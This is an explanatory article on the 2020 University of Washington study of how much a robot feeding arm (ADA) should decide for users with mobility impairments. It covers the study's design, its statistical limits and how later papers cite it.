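# Is more autonomy always better in robot-assisted feeding? The 2020 study by Siddhartha Srinivasa and colleagues

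## What does "more autonomy" mean for a robot that feeds someone?

In robot-assisted feeding, a robot arm picks up food and brings it to the mouth of a person who cannot easily do so. Intended users include people who have lost the use of their arms, for instance after a spinal cord injury. A few feeding machines are already on the market. One of them, Obi, repeats hand-programmed movements and does not adapt them to the user's behaviour or the position of the food, as Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues note in *WAFFLE* (2025). Research robots use cameras and software to find the food, choose how to pick it up and judge when to offer it. The person eating could make some of these choices instead. In 2020 a group at the University of Washington asked people with mobility impairments how much the robot should decide, and found no clear preference for a robot that decided more.

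Estimates of how many people need help with eating differ widely. The University of Washington's *How to train your robot to feed you dinner* (2019) gives about 1 million adults in the United States, based on 2010 census data. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), a paper on a new feeding utensil, gives almost 2 million, and Padmanabha and colleagues give 3.5 million. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. In the 2010 data, about 1.8 million people had difficulty eating, but only about 1 million needed another person's help. Receiving that help can bring anxiety, self-consciousness and a sense of burden.

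Siddhartha Srinivasa heads the Personal Robotics Lab at the University of Washington, which built the robot in the 2020 study. In *Robots' final frontier?*, the journalist Clive Thompson traces the project to Srinivasa's 2014 visit to a Chicago rehabilitation institute, where a paralysed 11-year-old girl said she wanted to be able to feed herself. In 2019 Srinivasa told the University of Washington that depending on a caregiver for every bite takes away a person's sense of independence, and that the goal was to "give people a bit more control over their lives". He did not want to replace caregivers, who would still set up the plate but could then do something else while the person ate.

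The study has seven authors, all then at the university's school of computer science: Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, Ethan Gordon, Rosario Scalise, Maria Cabrera, Anat Caspi, Maya Cakmak and Srinivasa. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020) uses "autonomy" to mean the robot's autonomy, which is how many decisions in the task it makes without asking the user. This differs from independence, the user's ability to eat without another person's help. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people also use "autonomy" for the user's own freedom. Tyler Schrenk, a paralysed man who tested the robot, told Thompson that other wheelchair users would welcome anything offering more autonomy, and he clearly meant their own.

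A robot that decides nearly everything can still make its user more independent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues quote one participant who found "a remarkable amount of independence" in the system, and another who liked the idea of eating quietly with nobody else around. Both comments are reported with the results of the full-autonomy trials.

### One bite, step by step

The robot is called ADA, which stood for Autonomous Dexterous Arm in 2020. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), which covers a later version, gives the first word as "Assistive". The arm is a JACO 2, a commercial product from the Canadian firm Kinova that many wheelchair users already mount on their chairs and steer with a joystick. Its two fingers hold a fork with a sensor that measures forces and torques, and a camera on the wrist records colour and depth.

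Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the arm to sit on a powered wheelchair. For the study they put it on a tripod at the same height, because participants needed to stay in their own customised chairs and each would have required a different mount. Software kept the arm clear of a box around the user's face, the arm stopped if the fork touched anything on its way to the user, and an operator sat nearby, ready to stop it.

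A bite starts when the user chooses a food, by voice or on a web page. The arm moves to a fixed position above the plate, and the software locates the chosen piece in the camera image. The next step is *bite acquisition*, picking the food up. ADA can push the fork in vertically or at a tilt, and the better choice depends on the food. In earlier experiments at the laboratory, which the University of Washington described in 2019, volunteers skewered soft bananas at an angle to keep them from slipping off the fork, and wiggled the fork into carrots and grapes. ADA uses the camera to guide its fork to the piece and the force sensor to control how hard it presses.

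The arm then lifts the food to a second fixed position and points the camera at the user's face. *Bite timing* is the decision of when to approach. ADA's automatic rule is to approach once the camera detects an open mouth, a cue that caregivers told the researchers they use themselves. Even this rule is hard to automate, because users hold their heads at different angles and the food on the fork can hide the mouth. The rule is also fairly crude. Padmanabha and colleagues point out that the right moment often depends on a subconscious sense, that several moments may work equally well, and that having to signal by opening the mouth can be distracting and intrusive, particularly around other people.

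In *bite transfer*, the last phase, the robot presents the fork either horizontally or at a tilt, stops, and signals that the food is ready. The user takes the bite, and the arm withdraws after a fixed wait. Two participants had little or no neck movement, so the researchers recalibrated the system to place the food inside their mouths.

Transfer depends on how the robot picked up the food. A robot can lift a carrot stick by spearing it in the middle, but Bhattacharjee told the University of Washington that the person will then struggle to bite it. Spearing one end and tilting the stick toward the mouth makes the bite easier. A bad choice of angle, whether by the person or the robot, can therefore make the food harder to eat two steps later.

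### Counting the user's decisions

The study's modes differ in which decisions they leave to the user. At low autonomy, the user chooses the food, the skewering angle, the moment of approach and the transfer angle. In each partial mode, the robot makes one of these four decisions. At full autonomy, the user chooses only the food, or can let the robot pick a piece at random.

| Mode | Food | Skewering angle | Moment of approach | Transfer angle | User's decisions |
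|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | User | User | User | User | 4 |
| Partial: automatic acquisition | User | Robot | User | User | 3 |
| Partial: automatic timing | User | User | Robot | User | 3 |
| Partial: automatic transfer | User | User | User | Robot | 3 |
| Full autonomy | User | Robot | Robot | Robot | 1 |

These are small steps. Each angle is a choice between two options on a screen, so a partial mode saves the user one selection per bite. And in every row of the table, the robot finds the food, plans the movement and carries it out.

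Even low autonomy is therefore very different from teleoperation, in which the user steers the arm directly. Teleoperation is difficult because the arm can move in many more ways than the joystick can. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) describe a typical arrangement in which the joystick controls two directions of movement at a time and the user presses a button to switch between three such pairs. They cite interviews in which owners of assistive arms said they generally do not try to eat with them, because it takes too much effort.

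One participant in the 2020 study had a Kinova arm with no autonomous features. He told Bhattacharjee and colleagues that bringing a single piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, though nobody timed it. The average trial with ADA took 1.5 minutes. Thompson reports that a JACO user told Srinivasa that 45 minutes was the time for three bites, or 15 minutes each. If this is the same man, one of the accounts is wrong. By either account, teleoperation would take at least ten times as long as ADA.

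### Errors against effort

Automation saves a lot of time, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it also brings errors. The robot may choose an angle at which the food falls off the fork, or approach at the wrong moment. In 2020 they thought that full autonomy might be a decade away and that many people could benefit from a partial solution sooner. They proposed automating what the robot does reliably and leaving the harder judgements to the user.

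But the user then has to communicate those judgements, and the people who most need a feeding robot often have the slowest means of doing so. Some participants worked a device by sipping and puffing on a tube. Others pressed a button with their heads, or touched a tablet with a tool they held in one hand. Voice control required a full set phrase for each command, such as "Alexa, ask the robot to feed me an apple". Choosing between two angles is easy for someone who can tap a screen, but harder for someone who must step through a menu with a head switch at every bite. Moving a decision from the robot to the user may therefore avoid an error, but it certainly adds work. It is hard to guess from the engineering whether users care more about the errors or the work.

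### What earlier studies had found

Two groups had already compared more and less autonomous robot arms, and in both cases users liked the more efficient option less than the researchers had expected.

One was Aman Behal's laboratory at the University of Central Florida. In 2010 Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, reported on ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm over three weeks to fetch everyday objects from two shelves. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. In the automatic group, the user clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. In the manual group, the user commanded each shift and rotation of the gripper.

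The automatic group needed far fewer commands, but its members rated the device's effect on their lives slightly lower. They averaged 2.00 on a questionnaire scored from −3 to +3, compared with 2.19 for the manual group. That difference is too small to show that people preferred manual control. The automatic group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.67, its members scored higher on the self-esteem part of the questionnaire (1.90 against 1.70), and Kim and colleagues report no significance test for the overall gap. They can say, however, that sparing people effort did not make them more satisfied.

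The 2010 paper calls the automatic mode faster, but Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, report comparable completion times at the end of the study. Practice may explain the difference. According to the laboratory's summary, Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF's *Clinical Activities*, the manual group caught up with practice, although the automatic mode stayed faster on the harder, lower shelf. The same summary gives a test statistic of Z = −7.96 for the difference in clicks. No rank test on ten people can produce a value that large, so the analysis must have counted individual trials, which makes the evidence look stronger than a sample of ten can support. There is still little doubt that the automatic mode saved effort.

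Kim and colleagues also found that satisfaction fell as the number of clicks rose, with a strong correlation in the automatic group (−0.90) and a weak one in the manual group (−0.30). They concluded that people tolerate a machine's poor performance less than their own. The sample was small, so this conclusion is tentative, but it bears directly on feeding robots, which will sometimes miss a piece of food.

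The other group included Srinivasa. Javdani and colleagues studied shared autonomy, in which the robot combines the user's joystick input with a plan of its own. To help, the robot has to work out what the user is reaching for. An older method, "blend", waits until it can predict one target with some confidence and only then assists. The authors' method, "policy", assists from the start by choosing movements that are useful for several possible targets at once. Formally, it picks the action

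$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability that the user wants target $g$, and $Q_g$ is the expected remaining cost of reaching that target if the robot takes action $a$ in state $x$ after the user's input $u$.

They first had ten people with robotics experience grasp objects on a table. Policy was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021), but people felt more in control with blend (p = 0.007). They also leaned toward preferring blend, averaging 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blend) to 7 (policy), where 4 meant neither, though this was not statistically significant. One participant conceded that policy was a little faster after some practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

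For the next experiment, which used food, the authors recruited 23 able-bodied people and excluded one. The rest positioned a fork above one of three bites using direct teleoperation, blend, policy and full autonomy in turn. Full autonomy was the fastest, and participants felt less in control with each increase in autonomy. This time they ranked policy above blend (p = 0.006), so losing some control did not put them off when the help came early enough to be useful. They also tended to rank direct teleoperation above full autonomy, although teleoperation was worse on every objective measure. This difference in ranking was not significant.

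In that last comparison, "full autonomy" meant that the algorithm also chose the bite, and many participants disliked it for that reason; one complained of not getting the marshmallow they wanted. ADA's full autonomy leaves the choice of food to the user, which removes the most obvious cause for complaint. Able-bodied people also need almost no effort to move a joystick, so keeping control is easy for them. Kim's participants did have severe impairments, but they were fetching objects from shelves, without a fork moving toward their faces. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found hardly any work on how the risk of errors affects what people want from a feeding robot, and they designed their study to address that question.

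## What did the study test, and what did it find?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to know how users weigh the effort of deciding against the robot's errors. Gordon, the study's second author, writes in the doctoral thesis *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) that the team thought errors could also make users feel less in control, and that the balance could depend on how severe the user's impairment was and how often the robot succeeded.

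Ten people came to the laboratory, eight men and two women, aged 28 to 57. Nine reported spinal cord injuries in the neck, at levels from C1, the highest, to C6. Higher injuries usually paralyse more of the body. The tenth had arthrogryposis, a condition present from birth that stiffens the joints. The researchers placed six people in a group with higher mobility limitations and four in a group with lower ones. The first group had injuries between C1 and C4. The second had three people with injuries between C4 and C6 and the man with arthrogryposis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not give the exact cutoff between the groups.

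They number the participants P1 to P10 but attribute comments by number only to the first four. P1 and P2 were in the group with higher limitations, and P3 and P4 were in the group with lower limitations.

All ten participants took part in both experiments. The researchers served only pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe, so that trouble with seeing or handling unusual food would not affect the results. In each trial, they asked the participant to take one bite off the fork, but let them discard it afterwards if they did not want to eat it.

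### Voice or tablet, fast or slow

In the first experiment, the robot always ran at full autonomy. Participants used either the voice interface or the web page, and the arm moved either slowly or fast. Its joints turned at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second in the slow setting and four times that speed in the fast one. The arm slowed down near the face in both settings. Each participant tried all four combinations of interface and speed alone, then all four again with a caregiver who ate the same fruit and chatted as usual. The order of the combinations was random.

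After each bite, participants rated the speed and the interface, and answered a technology acceptance questionnaire, which has standard items on whether a technology seems useful, easy to use and attractive. The researchers analysed the ratings with a general linear model, a common method for estimating the effects of several factors at once.

When participants ate alone, they rated the voice interface higher than the web page on every interface question except whether they had enough information (p < 0.001). When they ate with a caregiver, they rated the web page higher on every question except whether they would choose to use this robot (p < 0.05). A p-value below 0.001 means that if the interface made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

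The average ratings favour the web page in company, but individual participants disagreed about both interfaces. P2 said the voice interface interrupted and made it harder to keep a conversation going, which may help explain the ratings. P4 liked voice in company because he could tell the robot what he wanted and carry on talking, so removing that option because of the average ratings would have annoyed at least one person. P1 and P2 were comfortable using the web page over a shared meal, while P3 found it "too distracting during conversation". P4 thought it less disruptive in some ways because it did not interrupt anyone, but complained that the tablet got physically in the way.

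Speed made no significant difference to the ratings. When people ate alone, their ratings tended to favor the fast setting, even on the question about feeling safe. When they ate with others, the gap was smaller, and the safety ratings slightly favored the slow setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who were busy talking were not watching the arm come toward them. Participant P4 said that none of the fast movements had alarmed him and that he would not want some of the slower ones in daily life. P3 was happy with the speed of the approach but found the robot slow to select and pick up food.

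P1, who had an injury at C1, was clearest about what he wanted from such a robot: "one command and then I want the robot to decide everything else". He made one exception, saying "What I do want to control is the speed", and asked for an easy way for users to change it because people feed themselves at different speeds. He was still asking for full autonomy on the study's scale, which did not include speed among the decisions that separate one autonomy mode from another.

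### Seven bites with different amounts of help

The second experiment varied autonomy. The speed was now always fast, the interface was always the web page, and participants ate alone. Each participant completed seven trials in four blocks, which came in random order. One block was a single bite at low autonomy. The other three blocks each used a different partial mode, in which the robot took over acquisition, timing or transfer. Each of these had two bites, the first without an error and the second with an error staged by the researchers.

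The robot recovered by itself from every staged error after one try. In the timing error, it waited five seconds after detecting an open mouth before approaching. According to Gordon, the robot moved more erratically in the transfer error than in the other two. There were no errors at low autonomy because the researchers, assuming that people are experts at picking up food, had tuned the system so that any skewering angle the user chose would work.

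After each bite the participants gave three ratings, which the published charts show on a scale up to 5:

- how much control they had over the meal
- how much effort the bite took compared with full autonomy
- whether they would use the robot daily with this much effort

They also answered the ten-item technology acceptance questionnaire. None of the seven trials used full autonomy, so for the second rating they had to think back to the first experiment.

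Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the autonomy levels, but they reported some trends. Participants agreed that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy, and the partial modes did not reduce the effort. This is not very surprising, because even in a partial mode the robot stops twice to wait for an answer after the user has picked a food. Participants said they would use the robot despite the extra effort, and they tended to prefer low autonomy to the partial modes. The paper's main conclusion, that more autonomy is not always better, refers to this comparison between partial and low autonomy.

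P1 did not share the lean toward low autonomy. "I didn't like having it do step by step", he said after the trials, and he repeated that he wanted to ask for food and have the arm fly down and bring it. He also disliked the breaks between the robot's movements, and P3 agreed, saying "there was a lot of thinking going on".

Errors tended to lower the ratings for control and daily use, and transfer errors generally lowered them most. People may also have felt more in control with low autonomy than with a partial mode that went wrong, though this too was only a trend. Nobody noticed the timing error, probably because a five-second pause does not stand out when the robot already pauses several times per bite. For the in-person participants, the "timing with error" trial was therefore effectively a second error-free trial.

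The comments about errors were mild. P2 saw limitations in the system but said they would not stop him from using it: "Totally beats going hungry". P4 said none of the errors bothered him, and he liked that the robot tried something new after it failed to pick up a piece. He thought the autonomous mode was "better for most things unless there was an error", and suggested that the robot could ask him how to proceed when it failed. The study did not test this option, which would be a sixth mode where the robot decides by default and the user steps in after a failure.

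### Who gave the higher ratings

The researchers found clearer differences between people than between modes. In the first experiment, the group with higher limitations rated the robot as more useful, both alone (p = 0.031) and in company (p = 0.039). In the second, the same group gave significantly higher ratings for usefulness, attitude toward the robot and the questionnaire as a whole, but not for ease of use.

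This group also scored higher on the questions about control and effort and on the average of the three autonomy questions (p < 0.03). Bhattacharjee and colleagues confusingly call these items "autonomy preference". The scores are averages over all the modes, including low autonomy, and the gap between the groups did not vary significantly across modes. So the result does not mean that people with higher limitations wanted a more autonomous robot. A high effort score is not obviously favorable either, since high scores in the same charts indicate that low autonomy was hard work.

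The authors suggest that people with lower limitations expect more of a robot. They do not report measuring expectations directly, but Gordon adds some support, since participants with higher limitations would accept a lower success rate in picking up food than those with lower limitations. The pattern is also plausible because someone who can still manage part of a meal can compare the robot with feeding themselves, while someone paralysed from the neck down would otherwise be fed by another person. P1 said of feeding himself that it "isn't a little thing it's a huge thing". But with six people in one group and four in the other, a couple of enthusiasts or sceptics could produce much of the gap.

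### The online version

The researchers repeated the second experiment remotely with eight people, seven men and one woman, aged 25 to 77. They watched videos of an actor eating with the robot and then filled in the questionnaire. Their impairments were more varied and included spinal cord injuries, loss of strength in the joints and hands too shaky for eating. All saw the videos in the same order.

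Bhattacharjee and colleagues publish the online averages under five abbreviations and leave two of them, ITU and PE, unexplained. An earlier paper with Bhattacharjee as second author helps. Chen, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2017), in *Older adults’ acceptance of a robot for partner dance-based exercise*, used a similar questionnaire and defined its parts:

- Perceived usefulness (PU) is the user's belief that the technology will improve his or her performance.
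- Perceived ease of use (PEOU) is how free of effort the user expects it to be.
- Attitude (ATT) is the user's positive or negative feeling about using it.
- Intention to use (ITU) is how strongly the person intends to use it.
- Perceived enjoyment is how pleasant it is to use in its own right. Chen and colleagues shorten this to PENJ, and it is almost certainly what PE means in 2020.

These are the online averages for low autonomy and for the partial modes without errors:

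| | Low autonomy | Automatic acquisition | Automatic timing | Automatic transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 4.14 | 4.14 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Perceived ease of use | 3.67 | 3.81 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Attitude | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.14 | 4.07 |
| Intention to use | 4.00 | 3.57 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| Perceived enjoyment (PE) | 3.29 | 4.14 | 4.00 | 3.57 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Automatic timing has the highest average, or ties for it, on every measure except enjoyment. The authors suspect that this mode simply looks good on video, because viewers can see the robot respond to an open mouth. Low autonomy has the lowest average for ease, attitude and enjoyment, and ties for the lowest on usefulness. On intention to use, it scores higher than automatic acquisition and ties with automatic transfer.

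The averages also fit seven respondents better than eight. Intention to use was apparently measured with a single question, and every average for it is a multiple of one seventh. For example, 3.57 is 25 divided by 7, an average that eight people answering in whole numbers cannot produce. Perhaps one person did not finish. If there were seven respondents, the gap between 4.00 for low autonomy and 4.14 for automatic timing is one extra point from one person.

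Staged errors lowered 13 of the 15 averages for the partial modes. One stayed the same, and enjoyment of automatic transfer rose from 3.57 to 3.86. The timing error lowered all five ratings for its mode, although nobody in the laboratory had noticed it. The delay may be easier to spot from outside, or the small drops may be noise.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that the online participants usually preferred low autonomy to partial autonomy with errors, particularly errors in acquisition. The ratings for intention to use are consistent with this, with 4.00 for low autonomy and 3.43 for automatic acquisition with an error. But low autonomy scored below all three partial modes on attitude and enjoyment, even when those modes made errors. Participants may have thought the low-autonomy robot was dependable but boring.

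### How many misses are too many?

The researchers also asked participants what percentage of errors they would tolerate during a meal if the robot had more autonomy. On average, participants in the laboratory would accept errors about 30% of the time in acquisition and about 25% in transfer. The gap is small, but it makes sense that people would be stricter about transfer, because those errors happen close to the face.

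Thirty percent sounds abstract, so take a meal of 30 bites. If the robot makes 30 attempts to pick up food and fails in 30% of them, it misses 9 times and the user eats 21 bites. To eat all 30, the user needs more attempts:

$$\frac{30}{1-0.30}\approx 43$$

That is about 13 misses in one meal. If the attempts are independent, the robot will miss at least twice in a row on two or three of the 30 pieces. At the study's average of 1.5 minutes per trial, 30 bites take 45 minutes. The 13 misses add at most 20 minutes, and probably much less, because a miss ends before the arm moves to the user's face.

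Later work from the same laboratory uses a stricter figure. In *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions*, Gordon, Nanavati and colleagues write that users can generally tolerate failure in up to 20% of attempts, and in 2025 the University of Washington described 80% success as the threshold users had given in another study. Gordon explains that the in-person participants considered about 70% success good enough for daily use, and that the laboratory raised its target to 80% after averaging in the online answers. For the average to rise that far, the online group must have wanted about 90%, so the people who ate with the robot were much more forgiving than the people who watched it on video. A meal of 30 bites would involve seven or eight misses at 80% success, compared with 13 at 70%.

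Participants were answering a hypothetical question after a handful of bites with one staged miss. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, a later study by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, gives some idea of what such a meal is like in practice. The researchers used a newer version of the robot to feed whole meals to six people outside the laboratory. One man ate 31 bites in 45 attempts, and his meal took 54 minutes. His answers to a standard usability questionnaire gave the system an F. Another man ate 30 bites in 34 attempts, and his answers gave it an A+.

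The other meals don't clearly show that missing 30% of attempts is too many. A woman whose robot missed even more often, in 13 of 37 attempts, gave ratings worth a C, while a man whose robot missed only 4 of 19 gave ratings worth a D. The man who gave the F could sometimes feed himself, and he told Nanavati and colleagues that his own technique already did much of what the robot did. That fits the idea that people with more ability expect more from the robot, but another participant who could sometimes feed herself gave it a B+.

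## Does the study show that users prefer control to autonomy?

The 2020 data do not establish that users would rather stay in control, or that they don't mind who decides, though a reader could infer either from the claim that more autonomy is not always better. Ten people tried a robot that made one of four decisions for them, and the researchers found no clear preference for it over a robot that left all four decisions to the user.

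The result is easy to misread because the paper's wording varies from section to section. In the abstract, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that participants "did not have a preference" for partial over low autonomy. In the introduction, they write that people "may prefer the least amount of autonomy despite the extra effort required", but add that the differences were not statistically significant. In the results, they mention a "preference for the low-autonomy trial".

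### What ten people can show

A non-significant result can mean that users are indifferent, or that they have a preference the study was too small to detect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it.

A study's chance of detecting a real difference is its *power*, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To see what ten people can do, suppose that each of them rates two modes and a researcher runs a paired t-test, which uses the difference between each person's two ratings:

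$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of people. With ten people, $t$ must be above 2.26 or below −2.26 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The average difference in the sample therefore has to be at least $2.26/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.72$ standard deviations. Because samples vary, the true difference has to be larger, about one standard deviation, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. *Anogenital distance as a biomarker for endometriosis in adolescents*, a medical study, gives the same figure in its planning, with ten matched pairs for 80% power at a standardised difference of 1.0. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, a test with ten people would detect it less than a third of the time.

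A difference of one standard deviation is probably large here. Bhattacharjee and colleagues print a plus-or-minus figure beside each online average without saying what it is, but the figures for intention to use are consistent with standard errors for seven respondents. If they are standard errors, the standard deviations of those ratings were about 1 to 1.5 points on a scale up to 5. If the differences between modes varied about as much in the laboratory, the study would probably have missed a true preference of half a point, which could matter to someone who uses the robot at every meal.

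The t-test is only an illustration. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted a general linear model to all the trials, with mobility and autonomy level as factors. They do not mention a term for the individual participant. Without one, the model would have treated the gap between generous and harsh raters as noise, making a difference between modes even harder to detect. It would also have made the comparison between mobility groups look too certain, because it would have counted seven ratings from one person as if they came from seven people.

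To argue that users are indifferent, a researcher needs a different method. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes equivalence testing, in which the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter in practice and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. A confidence interval can serve a similar purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report neither for the autonomy levels, but one interval can be calculated from their online table.

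The average for enjoyment was 4.00 ± 0.00 with automatic timing and 3.29 ± 0.36 with low autonomy. A standard error of zero means that everyone gave automatic timing the same score, so all the variation in the difference comes from the ratings for low autonomy. For seven people, the 95% interval is

$$0.71 \pm 2.45 \times 0.36 \approx 0.71 \pm 0.88$$

or from about −0.2 to 1.6 points in favour of automatic timing. This is rough, and the gap is the second largest of the 15 between low autonomy and the error-free partial modes, so it is not typical. But the interval includes both no difference at all and a big advantage for the more autonomous robot. Other online ratings point elsewhere. Low autonomy also had the lowest average for attitude, yet it came close to the top for intention to use.

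Small samples were normal in the field. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) looked for power analyses in the proceedings of the 2020 conference on human-robot interaction, where the study appeared. Five of the 34 experiments with human participants reported one, and the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues was not among them. Bartlett and colleagues accept that a study may have to be small when its participants are hard to recruit, as powered-wheelchair users are, but they want researchers to acknowledge the low power and word their conclusions cautiously.

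Bhattacharjee and colleagues did some of this. They wrote more than once that "the current experiment" had found no significant differences, and they called the patterns trends. They did not say outright that they might have missed a real preference, but few researchers do. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) estimates that about 4% to 8% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant result explicitly consider that possibility.

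### The mode that nobody rated

The main gap in the design is that none of the seven trials used full autonomy, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. The study therefore cannot show whether people prefer full autonomy to low autonomy, though many readers will assume it compared the two. P1, who wanted to give one command and leave the rest to the robot, never got to rate that option against the others.

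The researchers may have had the data for a rough comparison of autonomy levels. In the first experiment, each participant ate one bite alone, using the web page, with the arm on its fast setting and the robot at full autonomy. The second experiment used the same conditions except for the autonomy level, and participants answered technology acceptance questions in both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report a comparison. It would have been imperfect, since everyone used full autonomy first, but it would have come closer to answering the question in the paper's title.

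The partial modes were a weak substitute for automating all three decisions because each removed only one. Someone who still has to answer two more questions before the food arrives may see little point in skipping one. Most of the benefit of automation may come when the robot stops asking questions and the user can look away from the screen. If so, the ratings for the three partial modes are weak evidence of how people would rate all three together.

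### Errors that only the robot could make

Each partial mode failed in one of its two trials. Low autonomy, which gave users the most control, was the only mode without a staged error. Any preference for it could therefore reflect a desire for control, for reliable feeding, or for both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not cover users who choose badly. They assume that users are experts, which is reasonable for people who pick up their own food, but someone who can use a fork may not know which of two angles suits a robot's fork. A user who picks the wrong angle at home will also lose the strawberry.

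They also explain that they had the robot always recover after one try so that the trials would be consistent across participants, and they concede that recovery may take longer in real life. This choice favours the automated modes, since a robot that dropped the same piece of apple four times would probably have received worse ratings.

Comparing low autonomy only with the error-free partial trials removes most, but not all, of the problem. The four blocks came in random order, so a participant had a two in three chance of seeing the robot fail at acquisition or transfer before trying low autonomy. Someone who has just seen the robot fail may be glad to take over.

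The order of trials within the blocks is another problem. The trial with the error always followed the matching error-free trial, so a lower rating might reflect either the error or the repetition of the procedure. The authors may have chosen this order because people can recognise a failure more easily once they have seen the robot succeed, though they don't give this explanation. They could have reversed the order for half the participants to separate the two effects.

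Because of the timing error, which nobody in the laboratory noticed, any change in ratings between the two timing trials would mostly reflect order or chance. Comparing those ratings is therefore a partial check on such effects, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not discuss the comparison.

Srinivasa and colleagues advise engineers to use human input where people can give it without much effort, to aim for an error rate that users accept instead of flawless performance, and to offer a choice of speeds and interfaces. This advice is easier to defend than the slogan about autonomy because it doesn't depend on users preferring control. It would make sense even if every participant had agreed with P1, as long as the robot still made mistakes.

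### Higher ratings are not a different preference

The gap in ratings between the two mobility groups also doesn't show that they prefer different modes. If one group rated every mode 4.5 and the other rated every mode 3.5, the groups would differ by a full point, but neither would prefer any mode to another. A difference in preference would make the gap change from mode to mode, which is called an *interaction* in statistics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not find a significant one.

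That does not prove the two groups want the same thing. Detecting an interaction usually takes more people than detecting an overall gap, and this study compared six people with four. The overall gap may also be smaller than it looks, because significant effects found in small studies tend to be exaggerated, as Bartlett and colleagues warn. A designer can't use this result to decide whether people with injuries high in the neck need a more or less autonomous robot.

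### How later papers cite the study

Researchers usually cite the study in a single sentence, and often make it sound more conclusive than it was. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, cite it for the claim that users tend to reject a highly autonomous system if it makes more errors. Errors did tend to lower the ratings, but people would put up with acquisition errors about 30% of the time, which hardly amounts to rejecting the robot. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that speed can influence how users perceive a robot, although speed made no significant difference to the ratings.

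Participants in the 2020 study never ranked full autonomy against the alternatives. Yet *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics* (Karim, Nanavati and colleagues, 2023), which Srinivasa co-wrote, cites the study and two others for the claim that users do not always like full autonomy best. The claim may well be true, but it goes beyond the 2020 study's data.

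In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), Yang, Patel and colleagues write that fully autonomous robots are undesirable for feeding and navigation because users want control at different points. They base this claim on other work, not on the 2020 study, whose result it would seriously overstate. They cite a study of a navigation assistant for blind travellers and a 2019 paper by five members of the Washington team, including Bhattacharjee and Cabrera, titled *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*.

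The 2019 paper does not support the sentence very well either. The researchers watched five people eat with the help of their caregivers, interviewed them, showed them a video of the robot and surveyed fifteen experts. They did not compare levels of autonomy. They criticised replacing caregivers with a fully automated system, and one interviewee wanted to set the robot's speed himself. But two others said they sometimes choose their next bite and sometimes don't. The researchers also cite a distributor of the commercial feeder Obi, who said that its minimal autonomy is a known barrier to acceptance. For example, users may bite the spoon so hard that it comes off, and then be unable to put it back.

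Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues cite the 2020 study as one of six works that highlight preferences for lower robot autonomy in tasks such as caring for oneself or others. That description is still too strong, because the preference for low autonomy was not statistically significant. Maya Cakmak is an author of all three papers, so unfamiliarity with the study cannot explain the wording.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, are more careful. Citing the 2020 study, they write that participants "tended to prefer" modes that took more effort but left them in greater control. This fairly describes the trend in the laboratory, but it leaves out that the trend was not significant and that the more autonomous modes each took over only one decision. A reader could easily suppose that people had turned down a robot that did everything.

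The most accurate of these citations is in *Control Without Control* (2026), where Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues write that users with mobility impairments "do not uniformly prefer" more autonomy. Participants' comments in the 2020 study are enough to support that, since P1 wanted the robot to decide nearly everything while P4 wanted it to consult him after a failure. Gupta and colleagues add that preferences depend on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour fits the situation. The 2020 study only partly supports this. Ratings of the two interfaces changed between eating alone and eating in company, but the questions about comfort concerned speed and interface rather than autonomy, and the researchers report no measure of predictability.

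In this small study, people with mobility impairments showed no clear preference for a feeding robot that made one more decision for them.

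## When should an assistive robot leave decisions to its user?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues advised engineers to use human input where it takes the user little effort. One participant, P4, wanted the robot to ask him only after a failure. Whether this works better than asking every time depends on how long the user takes to answer.

Suppose a question costs the user $c$ seconds and a failed attempt wastes $r$ seconds. The robot fails with probability $p$ when it chooses for itself, and the user's choice always works, as the 2020 authors assumed. Asking before every bite costs $c$. Acting first and asking only after a failure costs $p(r+c)$ on average. Asking first is therefore quicker only if

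$$c < \frac{p}{1-p}\,r$$

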